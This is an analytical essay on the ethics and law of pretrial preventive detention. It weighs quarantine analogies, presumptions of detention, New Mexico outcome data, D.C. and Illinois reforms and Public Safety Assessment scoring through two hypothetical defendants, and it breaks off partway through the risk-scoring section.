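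Antony Duff thinks that citizens owe one another trust, and that someone who gives others reason to doubt him may owe them reassurance. Mayson explains how this could justify restrictions before trial. If Dolan has a history of hiding from courts, he might have to reassure the court by reporting to an officer each week, even though he may be innocent of the robbery.

One could extend the duty to people who seem likely to commit new crimes. Mayson points out that if the duty depends only on how dangerous a person seems, Webb owes just as much reassurance as Dolan. If it depends on having culpably done something dangerous, the court must again assume that Dolan committed the robbery.

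Duff himself rejects this extension as a ground for detention. He thinks responsible people should be free to decide how to act, and that the state may coerce them only when they embark on a crime. He does not say whether a dangerous defendant might have to accept something milder than detention. It is much more plausible that an innocent man under suspicion should put up with a weekly appointment than that he should spend months in jail to reassure others.

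### The quarantine analogy

Most people accept that health officials may sometimes confine a traveller who might be carrying a dangerous virus, even though he has done nothing wrong and has not forfeited any rights. If quarantine is justified, the state can sometimes lock up an innocent person to protect others, and perhaps it can detain Dolan on the same basis.

Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, considers six arguments that preventive detention is always worse in at least one respect. He writes about offenders whom the state detains after they have served the punishment they deserve. But he assumes that their rights are at least as strong as those of people in quarantine, so much of his reasoning also applies to people awaiting trial.

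Four of the arguments concern the effects of detention, and Douglas answers them with counterexamples.

- Critics say that quarantine prevents more harm. But confining someone who lives in an affected area and has met nobody infected may achieve very little, while detaining an unreformed terrorist may prevent a great deal.
- Calling a man dangerous may make him more so. But officials can also infect a healthy person by quarantining him with the sick.
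- Being labelled dangerous carries a stigma. But so does HIV, and the stigma is often a moral one.
- Detention tends to fall on disadvantaged people and make their position worse. But tuberculosis is also especially common among prisoners, homeless people and immigrants.

Another argument is that criminal courts must not impose more suffering than a person deserves, whereas health officials have no such limit. Douglas sees no good reason to exempt health officials. They may not be able to judge well what each person deserves, but they know that almost nobody deserves quarantine. If undeserved confinement is always wrong, they should stop quarantining people too.

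Douglas's replies are fair, but they prove only that detention is not always worse than quarantine. He expressly leaves open that it is usually worse. In a footnote he mentions three other differences: detention is often harsher than quarantine, crime is harder to predict than infection, and milder alternatives to detention are easier to find. He thinks these differences aren't universal either, but they still matter a great deal to Dolan. A laboratory can often tell whether the traveller has the virus, and officials can let him go once he is no longer infectious, but no test would show whether Dolan was going to rob someone.

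The quarantine analogy also gives no reason to treat Dolan differently from Webb. If both men had been exposed to the virus, health officials would confine both, regardless of which one was awaiting trial. A judge who defends Dolan's detention as a kind of quarantine has therefore accepted parity between the two men.

She should also accept that the state owes Dolan what it owes people in quarantine. Douglas says officials should normally confine them in the least harmful and intrusive way, and treat the condition that makes them a risk. He cites Ferdinand Schoeman and Michael Corrado, who would also compensate them. Dolan should therefore have a decent room, regular contact with his sister, help with whatever makes him risky and compensation for his lost warehouse wages. Before his trial, the state can't claim that he has made himself liable to harsher treatment, as some people might say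 of convicted offenders.

Mayson also raises the possibility of paying everyone the state detains before trial. She suggests reconsidering whether to deduct that time from later sentences, because the deduction makes detainees look like guilty people who have started their punishment early. If the state puts Dolan in an ordinary jail and pays him nothing, it asks much more of him than of the traveller.

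### The autonomy objection

Douglas's sixth argument is the most serious. The traveller may infect people just by breathing near them, whereas Webb will hurt someone only if he chooses to. If the state jails Webb on a forecast that he will, it denies him the chance to choose not to.

Suppose the state jails 100 men with Webb's record, 30 of whom would otherwise commit a violent crime in the next six months. The other 70 would be jailed even though they would not have committed one. A better risk tool could reduce that number, but it would not answer the autonomy objection, which also applies to the 30. When they are jailed, they have not yet attacked anyone, and some may not even have thought of it. Each could still decide against it, for instance by walking away from a fight, but the state treats that decision as already made.

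It also leaves Webb with no way to stay free. Ordinarily, the state tells people what the criminal law forbids, threatens to punish them if they do it, and leaves the decision to them. Hart valued this because it lets people keep the state out of their lives by obeying the law. Webb has obeyed it since he finished his sentence. He cannot change his age or erase his record, so if those facts are enough to jail him, he cannot avoid jail by behaving well. If Dolan did not take the phone, he can make the same complaint.

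Douglas replies that it's hard to say what is disrespectful about acting on such a forecast. Highway engineers put up barriers because they expect some drivers to steer into oncoming traffic, and tax officials watch the very rich more closely because they expect more of them to cheat. Neither practice seems insulting. The state also doesn't have to think of Webb as an animal. It could detain him briefly and offer him therapy, which would make sense only if it thought he could respond to reasons. Douglas does allow that detention may be disrespectful if it rests on things a person is not responsible for, such as his age.

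These examples help to show that a forecast is not always an insult. But a barrier takes nothing from a careful driver, while jail prevents Webb from doing almost everything he could otherwise do with his day. Douglas says the severity of a measure should not affect whether its motive is disrespectful. Even if he is right, severity surely affects whether the measure wrongs the person. Webb can drop the complaint about disrespect and say instead that he was entitled to his liberty as long as he did not misuse it.

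The strongest reply is that the woman Webb might attack is a responsible agent too, and she has even less choice about the attack than he has about being detained. If the state always waits for him to decide, she suffers when he decides badly. Ferzan's example of the well shows that who bears the harm can matter even when nobody has forfeited anything. If you may kill the falling man, it is because asking you to put his life before yours would be unfair.

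This seems right when the harm is very grave and almost certain, as with Justice Stevens's person who is about to kill a group of people. It is much less convincing at the levels of risk courts usually deal with. The Public Safety Assessment is the most widely used tool in the state systems. Mayson reports that about 8 per cent of the defendants it flags as high risk for violence are arrested on a violent charge within six months, whereas the man in the well is certain to kill you. Detaining more people may also leave some future victims worse off. In the Houston study, detention substantially increased the chance that a misdemeanour defendant would face a new charge within eighteen months.

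The autonomy objection does not rule out all preventive detention, but it makes a modest forecast look like a very poor reason to jail someone. The victims' reply also gives no reason to detain the accused rather than anyone equally risky, because the woman has just as strong a claim to protection from Webb as from Dolan.

### Slobogin's theory of preventive justice

The American law professor Christopher Slobogin defends preventive detention, but with limits that would protect Webb. Slobogin, in *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness*, considers the objections that predictions are unreliable, that detention is disguised punishment, that it violates the principle of legality and that it dehumanises people. He concludes that none of them justifies a complete ban. Slobogin (2011), in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, sets out seven principles for every kind of preventive detention:

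1. The person must have committed a crime or done something that poses an imminent risk of one.
2. The government must prove a risk in proportion to the length and nature of the detention.
3. It must use the least drastic means of preventing the harm, which will often rule out confinement or require treatment.
4. Any system of detention separate from criminal justice may cover only people whom even a strong prospect of serious punishment would be unlikely to deter.
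5. The government must prove risk with statistical estimates or, if there are none, with the person's previous antisocial conduct.
6. The person may answer with a clinical assessment, even if it is less reliable than the statistics.
7. Officials must review the detention periodically, and the person must have a say.

The first principle directly answers Mayson's question. Slobogin imagines a psychopath in a gang committed to defending its territory. Even if we were nearly certain that this man would soon be violent, Slobogin would not allow his detention until he had committed a crime or done something obviously leading to one. Otherwise, officials could lock up almost anyone they thought was risky. Law-abiding people would also have to avoid harmless situations that raised their risk scores, which some could not do because they were poor or ill. Webb has served his sentence for the assault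 and has done nothing since, so he should stay free.

This is a better reason than forfeiture for treating the two men differently, because it does not depend on the idea that Dolan deserves less protection. It limits officials' power by requiring them to point to something a person has done. But the robbery is only alleged. Slobogin accepts that police may act on a reasonable suspicion that someone is about to commit a crime, but he has brief street stops in mind. It would be strange if the same sort of suspicion about a past robbery were enough to jail Dolan for months.

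Police also have a lot of control over who faces a charge. Mayson notes that they arrest people in poor and minority communities for drug and other minor offences out of proportion to those communities' share of such crimes. Slobogin's first principle would do little to restrain officials there if any arrest satisfied it, but much more if the government had to bring strong evidence of a serious crime.

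Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, applies the theory to sentencing. The law would set a range of punishment for each crime according to what offenders deserve. Once an offender had served the minimum, a parole board would have to release him unless a risk tool showed a high risk that he would commit a violent crime. This avoids the main difficulty about Dolan, because everyone in the scheme has already been convicted.

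Slobogin also replies to the autonomy objection, saying that courts treat a man's age as evidence of what he will choose to do and do not detain him for being young. In a murder trial, jurors may likewise consider that the accused was married to the victim, although there is nothing wrong with being married. The comparison is useful, but the jurors are investigating a choice that somebody has already made. Webb has not yet made his choice, and he can still make the forecast wrong if the state leaves him free.

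Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, asks whether preventive detention could be a form of punishment. He thinks a measure counts as punishment only if its purpose is to deprive and censure someone, and that the state can use punishment to keep dangerous people from offending. In a passage Slobogin quotes, Husak proposes replacing the rule that punishment requires a criminal act with a rule that the state may detain people only for characteristics they can control. Under this rule, the state might be able to punish Webb for remaining dangerous if he could leave a violent gang and refused.

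This would give Webb a way to stay out of jail, which partly answers the autonomy objection. But he cannot change many of the facts that raise a risk score, such as his age and past convictions, so those facts would not qualify. Calling detention a punishment also creates a problem for bail, since American law forbids punishing people before they are convicted. Husak's proposal might let the state lock up Webb after a trial, but it would not help the judge justify jailing Dolan before trial.

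## Choosing between detention by type of charge and assessment of the individual

If the state may sometimes detain people as dangerous, someone must decide whether Ray Dolan is one of them. Lawmakers can decide in advance for everyone charged with robbery, or they can leave the decision to the judge who hears Dolan's case.

Mandatory detention takes the decision away from the judge. If robbery is on the list, she must send Dolan to jail, and his lawyer has no chance to argue that he is harmless. The prosecutor has to support the charge but doesn't have to prove anything about what Dolan would do if released.

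In an individual hearing, the prosecutor bears the burden of proof. New Mexico's constitution, amended by voters in 2016, lets judges detain anyone charged with a felony, but only if the prosecutor requests a hearing and proves by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would reasonably protect other people. If that evidence is weak, a defendant can stay silent and still be released.

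A presumption of detention falls between these two. Once the prosecutor has shown probable cause for a listed charge, the judge assumes that no conditions would keep the public safe, and Dolan's lawyer has to give the judge a reason to think otherwise. American lists vary a great deal. *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?* (Moore, Ferguson and Guerin, 2023) mentions alleged "drug kingpins" in Maryland and, in New Jersey, people accused of murder or another crime that carries a life sentence. California passed a presumption of detention for people "assessed as high risk" in 2018, and voters repealed it two years later.

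Lawyers distinguish a burden of production, the duty to put forward some evidence, from a burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the judge. In *United States v. Jessup* (1985), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, held that a federal presumption shifts only the burden of production. Dolan's lawyer could meet that burden by describing Dolan's job and his home with his sister. The prosecutor would then have to persuade the judge, as in any other hearing. But the judge would also weigh the lawmakers' general view that people facing such charges are risky alongside the facts about Dolan.

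So Dolan would not have to prove that he is safe, but he would still be worse off than in New Mexico, because the judge would hold against him a generalisation that the prosecutor never had to prove. It will barely affect her decisions if she gives it little weight, but if she gives it a lot, she will detain people when the prosecutor has no other convincing evidence of danger.

### The case for rules

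Raúl Torrez and Dianna Luce, two New Mexico district attorneys, wanted judges to give the charge more weight. They sat on a committee that reviewed the state's detention rules in 2020, and wrote a dissent, *Minority Report* (Torrez and Luce, 2020), after the committee rejected their proposal. They asked for a presumption in favor of detaining people accused of certain serious violent felonies, of carrying a gun during a felony, or of causing death or great bodily harm. It would also have covered some people with a recent conviction for such a crime.

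Torrez and Luce argue partly from precaution. Judges in the Albuquerque district released 1,501 people after refusing a prosecutor's request to detain them, and by the prosecutors' count about 23 per cent committed new crimes while their cases were pending. Released defendants in the county accounted for 71 domestic violence cases. A man who is wrongly detained loses months of his life, but somebody else may die if he is wrongly released. Torrez and Luce therefore think a murder charge should be enough for a judge to start with a presumption of detention.

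Torrez and Luce also worry that judges and risk tools give too much weight to a person's record. David Berkowitz, the "Son of Sam" killer, had no criminal history when police arrested him in 1977. A tool based mostly on past convictions and missed hearings would probably have given him the lowest scores and recommended release. His case is a good reason not to rely on the score alone. But any judge at an individual hearing would have heard what Berkowitz was accused of, and New Mexico's rules already require judges to consider whether the charge is for a crime of violence. Torrez and Luce reply that judges have repeatedly released people accused of serious violence, even after finding them dangerous, because the prosecutor could not point to any earlier breach of release conditions.

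Torrez and Luce's evidence on consistency is more striking. Prosecutors took 108 people to detention hearings in state court and then in federal court, over the same incident and with the same criminal record. State judges detained 56 and federal judges detained 100. Torrez and Luce conclude that the federal courts held 44 dangerous people whom the state courts would have released. But a federal judge's decision to detain someone doesn't prove that the person was dangerous, because federal law has presumptions in favor of detention and also allows detention for flight risk, which New Mexico's does not. The comparison shows that the law greatly affects how many people are jailed, but not which court was right.

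Torrez and Luce also think that New Mexico's judges are too lenient. Albuquerque prosecutors asked for detention in only 12.6 per cent of felony cases, whereas New Jersey prosecutors asked for it in 49 per cent of eligible cases. One would expect judges to agree more often with prosecutors who request detention so selectively, but Albuquerque judges refused 51.6 per cent of the requests, slightly more than New Jersey judges did. This argument assumes that the prosecutors had picked the right people, an assumption that Moore and colleagues later tested.

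Rules based on the charge can also save time. In Washington, D.C., a person accused of a violent crime may wait in jail for up to three days before his detention hearing. According to the Pretrial Services Agency for the District of Columbia's *Release Rates for Pretrial Defendants in the Superior Court, Washington, DC* (2026), courts later released the accused in 46 per cent of the felony cases in which they had first detained him. Those people spent time in jail partly because the system needed time to consider them individually. A presumption of detention would not remove the wait, because the defence would still need a hearing to rebut it. Of the rules that favour detention, only mandatory detention removes the hearing, and it keeps everyone it covers in jail. A rule that released everyone facing a minor charge would be just as quick.

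### The case against rules

A charge is an accusation that no court has tested. A judge needs only probable cause to apply a typical presumption of detention, and many felony arrests never lead to a conviction. In 2022 the mayor of Chicago defended detaining people accused of violent crimes by saying that local prosecutors charge only when they have proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so that "when those charges are brought, these people are guilty". But a trial exists to test whether prosecutors have that proof.

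Prosecutors also choose the charge. Dolan allegedly shoved a man and took his phone, which one prosecutor might call robbery and another might call theft and a minor assault. If robbery brings a presumption of detention and theft does not, that choice may decide whether Dolan keeps his warehouse job. The prosecutor, his opponent in the case, would gain from his detention because people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. Moore and colleagues warn that prosecutors might raise charges to trigger a presumption. They add that police who search some groups more aggressively will find more guns on them, so a rule about firearms will apply to more people in those groups.

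A list of charges also leaves out most of what the judge could find out about the person. Of two men accused of the same robbery, one might be a 24-year-old with a job and a home, and the other might have told his cellmate whom he plans to rob next. Mandatory detention treats them alike. A presumption of detention lets the first man's lawyer point out the difference, but only if the lawyer has had time to collect the facts, which is unlikely on the morning after an arrest.

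Defenders of rules can fairly answer that hearings are often not very individualized either. A judge who has a few minutes and a police report may apply a private rule about robbery. Moore and colleagues cite Slobogin's view that human judgments are less individualized than people like to think, and that elected judges who respond to political pressure have caused much of the current level of imprisonment. If so, people who distrust judges have as much reason to worry about harsh ones as about lenient ones. A published list at least lets Dolan's lawyer see the rule and challenge it.

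Lawmakers can also use a list of charges to limit detention. New Mexico allows preventive detention only for felonies, and the Supreme Court in *Salerno* relied partly on the fact that the federal law covered only serious charges. Under such a list, the prosecutor must still prove that a defendant charged with a listed offense is dangerous. This gives some of the consistency that Torrez and Luce want, because no judge can jail an alleged shoplifter as dangerous. It also doesn't require anyone to treat the accusation as proof of what the accused will do next. The objections to detention by charge apply only when the charge replaces evidence about the person.

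### Rulings on automatic detention

International human rights bodies have mostly accepted these objections. In General Comment No. 35 (2014), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that courts must decide in each case whether detention is reasonable and necessary for a purpose such as preventing flight, interference with evidence or further crime. It also said that states should not make detention mandatory for everyone facing a particular charge, or base its length on the sentence the charge could bring. The Committee's comments are influential but not binding. The United States has ratified the Covenant, but its courts don't enforce it directly, so Dolan could not win his release by citing the comment.

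In *Caballero v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights considered a British law of 1994 that barred courts from granting bail to anyone accused of murder, manslaughter, rape, attempted murder or attempted rape who already had a conviction for such a crime. Clive Caballero was charged with attempted rape and had a conviction for manslaughter. The government conceded that the rule breached Article 5, even though his charge and record were good candidates for justifying automatic detention, if any could. The court accepted the concession with little argument of its own. Parliament had by then changed the law to allow bail in exceptional circumstances.

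*Ilijkov v. Bulgaria* (2001) went further and also covers presumptions. Bulgarian law required detention for people accused of serious crimes unless they could show there was not even a hypothetical danger of flight, new offences or interference with the case. The Strasbourg court held that mandatory detention is in itself incompatible with Article 5. It also held that making prisoners prove they should be free reverses Article 5, under which liberty is the rule and detention the exception. A law may presume that certain facts are relevant to the risk, but the authorities must still show convincingly, from concrete facts, that this person's detention is necessary. Breyer's version of a presumption might pass this test if the prosecutor had good evidence about Dolan, but not if the judge relied on the general view of robbery suspects to fill a gap in that evidence.

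Mexico has gone furthest toward detention by type of charge. Article 19 of its constitution lists crimes for which a judge must order detention automatically, without considering the purpose of detention or whether a milder measure would be enough. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights condemned this in two judgments published in 2023, *Tzompaxtle Tecpile and others v. Mexico* and *García Rodríguez and another v. Mexico*. The men in the second case, Daniel García Rodríguez and Reyes Alpízar Ortiz, had spent more than seventeen years in detention without a final verdict. The court told Mexico to bring its laws, including its constitution, into line with the American Convention on Human Rights.

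Mexico then amended Article 19 to add extortion, smuggling, offences with false tax invoices, and offences involving fentanyl and other synthetic drugs to the list. The amendment took effect at the end of 2024. It also requires judges to apply the article literally, which makes it harder for them to follow the Inter-American Court in an individual case. Supporters of automatic detention say that it protects the public from organised crime and from judges whom gangs can bribe or threaten. This distrust of judges is more serious than New Mexico's, because a corrupt judge could release a dangerous man after any hearing, however strong the evidence. But it doesn't explain why invoice fraud should lead to automatic detention. And because the charge alone is enough, a false charge can get an innocent man locked up without anyone bribing the judge.

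### What presumptions would have done in New Mexico

These rulings mostly treat automatic detention as wrong in principle. Lawmakers who favour it usually believe that it picks out dangerous people. Moore and colleagues tested that belief with records of 15,134 people who faced felony charges in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, between July 2017 and June 2021. All of them were free for at least part of the time before their case ended, because the prosecutor did not ask for detention or a judge refused it.

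A presumption would have kept some of these people in jail, but the courts released them, so Moore and colleagues could see what those people did after release. For each proposed rule, the researchers counted how many people it covered, how many of those were charged with a new offense allegedly committed before their case ended, and how many were not. They assumed that each rule would detain everyone it covered.

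The table lists some of the rules, including three bills that New Mexico's legislature considered in 2021 and 2022 but did not pass. The last column is the number of people each rule covers divided by the number of them who faced a new violent felony charge.

| People the rule would detain | Number | No new charge | New violent felony charge | Detained per violent felony charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
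| Everyone released, for comparison | 15,134 | 82% | 3% | 33 |
| Accused of any violent felony | 5,986 | 86% | 4% | 26 |
| Accused of a first-degree felony | 136 | 89% | 3% | 34 |
| Accused of a firearm offence | 408 | 77% | 4% | 26 |
| Three or more violent convictions | 970 | 77% | 5% | 21 |
| Two or more missed hearings in two years | 2,714 | 71% | 4% | 24 |
| House Bill 80: serious charge and a bad record | 2,926 | 81% | 5% | 19 |
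| House Bill 5: serious violent or gun charge | 2,403 | 85% | 4% | 26 |
| House Bill 27: serious charge or past violations | 9,501 | 80% | 4% | 27 |

The three bills left some terms open, so Moore and colleagues approximated them. On any reading, the rules did little better than chance. House Bill 27 would have detained nearly two thirds of the people whom the courts released. Of that group, 4 per cent faced a new violent felony charge, compared with 3 per cent of everyone released. People accused of a violent felony were slightly less likely than the rest to face any new charge, so the violent charge was of very little use in identifying who was dangerous, although Torrez and Luce were right that people accused of violence who offend again tend to do so violently.

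Across all the rules, between 71 and 90 per cent of the people covered faced no new charge. Moore and colleagues call this the false-positive rate, but it is a false-positive share, the fraction of people detained who would not have done what was feared. Lawmakers usually defend these rules as a way to stop serious violence, yet this measure counts a rule as correct even if the person's later charge was for shoplifting. If the feared event is a violent felony, the false-positive share is at least 95 per cent for every rule based on the charge or the person's record.

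A risk score did somewhat better than the lists. Among the 453 people who had both the Public Safety Assessment's highest score for new crime and its separate warning for violence, 7 per cent faced a new violent felony charge. Detaining them all would have meant jailing about 15 people for each such charge. Moore and colleagues still oppose using the score alone to detain anyone, and they would be very surprised if any rule combining charges, records and scores could bring the number jailed per charge below ten.

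They also checked the claim that prosecutors know whom to detain. Judges refused the prosecutor's request to detain 1,411 of the people in the data. Of these, 78 per cent faced no new charge and 4 per cent faced a charge for a violent felony, again close to the figures for everyone released. So the people released over prosecutors' objections were not an especially dangerous group. Prosecutors may have done much better in the cases where judges agreed with them, but nobody can observe what those people would have done if released.

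#### How much crime a presumption could prevent

The governor's office replied to an earlier report from the same project by pointing out that nearly 100 people in it had faced new violent felony charges while on release, and that each charge meant a victim and a family. This is a fair reminder that a small percentage can hide a lot of suffering, and that a group's low risk is no comfort to a victim. But percentages can also hide the suffering of people in jail. Judging House Bill 27 means weighing 350 violent felony charges against the 7,603 people who went home and faced no new charge.

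Moore and colleagues also looked at how much of the county's crime a presumption of detention could prevent. Released people who were already accused of a violent felony accounted for 228 of 8,366 violent felony cases, or about 3 per cent. Detaining them all would therefore have prevented at most that share, if each new charge represents one crime that nobody else would have committed.

Someone who thinks a violent crime is much worse than a needless detention may accept this tradeoff. On a narrower reading of House Bill 27, the rule does as much good as harm if failing to prevent a violent crime is about twelve times as bad as jailing someone who would have faced no new charge. But anyone who raises that ratio to sixteen has a reason to jail everyone accused of a felony. This is a serious problem for the argument from precaution, because if the possibility of a fatal mistake justifies detaining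 people who are barely riskier than average, it comes close to justifying detaining everyone.

#### Limits of the data

A charge is an imperfect sign of a crime. Victims report only about half of aggravated assaults and robberies to the police, and the police don't solve every reported case, so some of the people with no new charge must have committed a crime. Some new charges were also wrong. Moore and colleagues mention a study in Los Angeles in which fewer than a third of new arrests before trial led to convictions, though some of those cases were still open. The number of missing crimes would have to be very large to justify the rules. Even if three times as many people had committed a violent felony as were charged with one, about 89 per cent of those covered by House Bill 27 would not have committed one.

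The study also leaves out cases that were still open in June 2021. Torrez and Luce had objected to the same omission in earlier figures from the county, noting that a case can stay open because the accused committed a new crime and is now wanted. Some of the people released also spent part of the time in jail, where they had less chance to offend. Both facts probably make the released group look safer than it was.

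The study's most important limit is that its data cover only people who were released. Judges had already detained others, presumably including many of the most dangerous. Of the 136 released people accused of a first-degree felony, 89 per cent faced no new charge, but prosecutors had not sought to detain them or judges had thought them safe enough to release, so the figure cannot be assumed to hold for all such defendants. The study is good evidence against adding a presumption to a system that already has detention hearings. It is much weaker evidence about places where judges have no power to detain dangerous people openly, and it does not measure how many of the people New Mexico already detains would have offended.

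Real judges would also let some people rebut the presumption. If they released the right ones, the people still detained would be more dangerous as a group than the table suggests. But judges would have to choose whom to release by assessing each person, which is the method the presumption was supposed to improve on.

### Statutes as algorithms

A statute that tells judges to detain anyone facing a particular charge works like a line of computer code, in that it checks a fact about the accused against a condition and returns an answer. Moore and colleagues conclude that people should examine such laws as closely as they examine risk tools. Critics of a tool ask for its error rates, its effect on different racial groups and a test on local data. Legislators rarely ask for this information before voting for a presumption of detention, even though it may put far more people in jail than a tool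 would.

Some courts use a release matrix, a locally written table that turns risk scores into recommendations. In some places, the highest scores lead to a recommendation of detention, which Moore and colleagues regard as effectively a presumption of detention. Officials in New Jersey and San Francisco used the Public Safety Assessment in this way, although its designers now say it makes no recommendation about whether to release or detain anyone.

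A statute differs from a score in that elected lawmakers vote for it in public and anybody can read which charges it lists. Lawmakers can also have reasons other than prediction. They might think that even a small chance of a second killing is intolerable, and so treat an alleged murderer differently from an alleged thief who is more likely to offend. That is a judgment about how much risk to accept, which an error rate cannot refute. But lawmakers who defend a presumption by saying that it identifies dangerous people are making a prediction, and should have to show that it is accurate.

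Predictions might be more accurate for some crimes than for others. Moore and colleagues mention a machine-learning forecast for domestic violence cases, in which 21 per cent of the people flagged were arrested again before trial. They did not examine domestic violence rules separately, and the offence is unusual in that the likely victim is often a particular person the accused knows well.

### The District of Columbia's presumption

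In July 2023, during a surge in killings and carjackings, the Council of the District of Columbia passed an emergency law that greatly widened the city's presumption of detention. Under the older rule, a robbery charge brought the presumption if the victim was physically injured or there was another aggravating fact, such as a weapon. Dolan was unarmed and not already on release, so whether the presumption applied to him under that rule depended largely on whether the shove had hurt anyone. The new law covered every crime of violence, so a robbery charge alone would be enough.

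Councilmember Brooke Pinto, the main sponsor, wants a presumption because of a 1999 appeals court ruling. By her account, reported in the Washington Times (2025), the court ruled that the evidence in charging documents was not enough to jail someone for the whole of a case. Without a presumption, she said, a judge cannot hold a person on the facts of the offence alone, "no matter how heinous the offense is".

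This is the best argument for the law, but it also shows what is wrong with the law. The city's Criminal Justice Coordinating Council's *An Analysis of Pretrial Detention Before and After Secure DC* (2025) explains that, after the defence has responded, the prosecution must still prove that no release conditions would keep people safe. Opponents therefore exaggerate when they say that the accused must prove his innocence. But if Pinto is right, the presumption matters most when the prosecutor's only convincing evidence of danger is the alleged offence, and the trial has yet to decide whether the accused committed it.

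The Coordinating Council compared the same six months, August to January, in three successive years. Its counts imply that, after a detention hearing, courts detained 31 per cent of people accused of a crime of violence in the period before the emergency law, 38 per cent in the next period and 48 per cent in the one after Secure DC, a broader law that the D.C. Council passed in March 2024. The presumption may have caused this increase, but detention also rose, from 18 to 21 and then 26 per cent, among people accused of "dangerous crimes", a separate category for which the list of triggering circumstances hardly changed. The larger rise for both groups came after Secure DC, although only 16 of the 6,033 people arraigned in that period faced any of the charges it added. Prosecutors or judges may have become tougher for other reasons, and the Coordinating Council says that its figures cannot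 show what caused the change.

They also cannot show whether the city became safer. Mayor Muriel Bowser credited the law with helping to cut violent crime, which was 43 per cent lower in June 2025 than two years before, according to The 51st's *Wilson Building Bulletin*. But many things affect the crime rate, and detention could explain such a fall only if released defendants would otherwise have committed a large share of violent crime. Across the three periods, judges released 760 people after detention hearings for violent or dangerous crimes. Prosecutors charged seven of them with a new violent or dangerous crime while they were on release. Judges presumably released the safest people, so this figure doesn't show what the people they detained would have done. It does suggest that judges at these hearings released few people who soon turned violent.

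Lawmakers also disagree about race. The Council's Office of Racial Equity expects the wider presumption to harm Black residents most, because more of them will be in jail. Pinto has replied that Black men are also most of the victims of deadly violence in the city. Both can be true, but Pinto's reply would be stronger if anyone had shown that the presumption prevented deaths.

In June 2025 the Council voted at first reading to make the wider presumption permanent, except for robberies in which nobody was injured. It then extended the existing rules to the end of 2026 instead and asked for another study. The issue has returned in Title VI of the Supporting Survivors Omnibus Amendment Act of 2026, a bill mostly about domestic violence. The ACLU of DC's *ACLU-D.C. to the D.C. Council* (2026) urged members to vote no unless they amended the bill, which it said would make the expanded presumption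 permanent for both adults and young people.

The first vote was due on 1 December 2026. *Packed Agenda Keeps Productive Council Burning the Midnight Oil* (Gibson, 2026) explains that nearly all important bills in the District need two votes. The bill has evidently passed the first, since Free DC's campaign page *Tell DC Council*, dated 7 December, asks members to remove Title VI before a second vote on 15 December. Judges in the District could detain dangerous defendants long before 2023 and will still be able to if Title VI fails, although the campaign warns that the bill would make pretrial detention permanent. The second vote will decide whether judges return to the narrower presumption.

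### Individual proof in Illinois

Illinois uses the charge to limit who may be detained, but also requires evidence about the person. Its Pretrial Fairness Act, which took effect in September 2023, abolished money bail and limited the charges for which a court can order detention. The prosecutor must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the accused is a danger or is very likely to flee, and that nothing short of jail would deal with the risk.

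In the first year of Illinois's Pretrial Fairness Act (PFA), average jail populations fell by 14 per cent in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and in other urban counties, and by 25 per cent in rural ones. Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025) found in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* that numbers had risen again by July 2025. The statewide total was still lower than before the Act, but Cook, Lake and Kane counties had more people in jail awaiting trial than before.

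Olson and colleagues can't yet say why, but local officials told them that courts were jailing more people for breaking the conditions of their release. The strict standard applies only to the first decision to detain. If Dolan went home and then missed a hearing, the judge could jail him for up to 30 days. She could also revoke his release for some violations on much less evidence, even if neither the original charge nor the violation would have allowed detention at the start. This would take time to show up in the jail figures, since people have to be released before they can break the conditions.

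Many more people now live under such conditions. The number of people either in jail or under supervision before trial rose by 17 per cent between July 2023 and July 2025, and supervision alone grew by 138 per cent in rural counties. Olson and colleagues think much of this growth came from a new state agency, which gave judges a supervision service that most counties had never had. The Act itself may have contributed less. Whatever the cause, a defendant who would once have been released on a promise alone may now have a supervising officer and more conditions he could violate.

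Illinois also gives some support to Torrez and Luce's complaint about consistency. Under the same statute, how often prosecutors asked for detention and how often judges agreed varied widely by county. Some of that variation may reflect differences in the cases, but two people with the same charge and history could easily get different results in neighboring counties. A presumption of detention would probably narrow the gap by jailing more people. Publishing each county's rates and letting higher courts review the reasons for detention would also narrow it, without treating the charge as evidence of what someone will do next.

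## Estimating the risk and checking the estimate

If the judge has to base her decision on Ray Dolan's own circumstances, she needs an estimate of what he would do if she released him. She can form one from the police account, his record and what the lawyers tell her. In many American courts she would also see his scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). His lawyer could recalculate them from the published rules, and researchers have compared such scores with what thousands of people did after their release.

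### How the PSA scores a person

The researchers who built the PSA searched records of past cases for the facts that best predicted missed hearings and new arrests. *Public Safety Assessment* (Laura and John Arnold Foundation, 2016) reports that they used 1.5 million cases, but *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports about 750,000. The researchers kept nine facts and gave each a number of points. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), the points appear to be rounded results from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome. Most risk tools that courts use are of this older kind and don't use machine learning.

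The PSA covers missed hearings to which the court responds with a warrant or a similar order, any new arrest while the person is on release, and arrest for a violent offence. Dolan would get a score from 1 to 6 for missed hearings, another for new arrests, and a yes or no for violence, known as the violence flag.

Suppose his theft conviction was a misdemeanour for which he did not go to jail, he missed court 23 months ago and the judge issued a warrant, and he has no other case open. The table applies the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). It is only an illustration, because the organisation's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) strictly prohibits courts from calculating scores by hand, to avoid mistakes. A dash means the fact is not used in that score.

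| Fact about Dolan | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or older | – | 0 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Not aged 20 or younger with a violent charge | – | – | 0 |
| No other charge pending | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
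| No missed hearing before that | 0 | – | – |
| No past sentence to jail or prison | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | 3 of 7 | 2 of 13 | 3 of 7 |
| **Result** | 4 out of 6 | 2 out of 6 | No flag |

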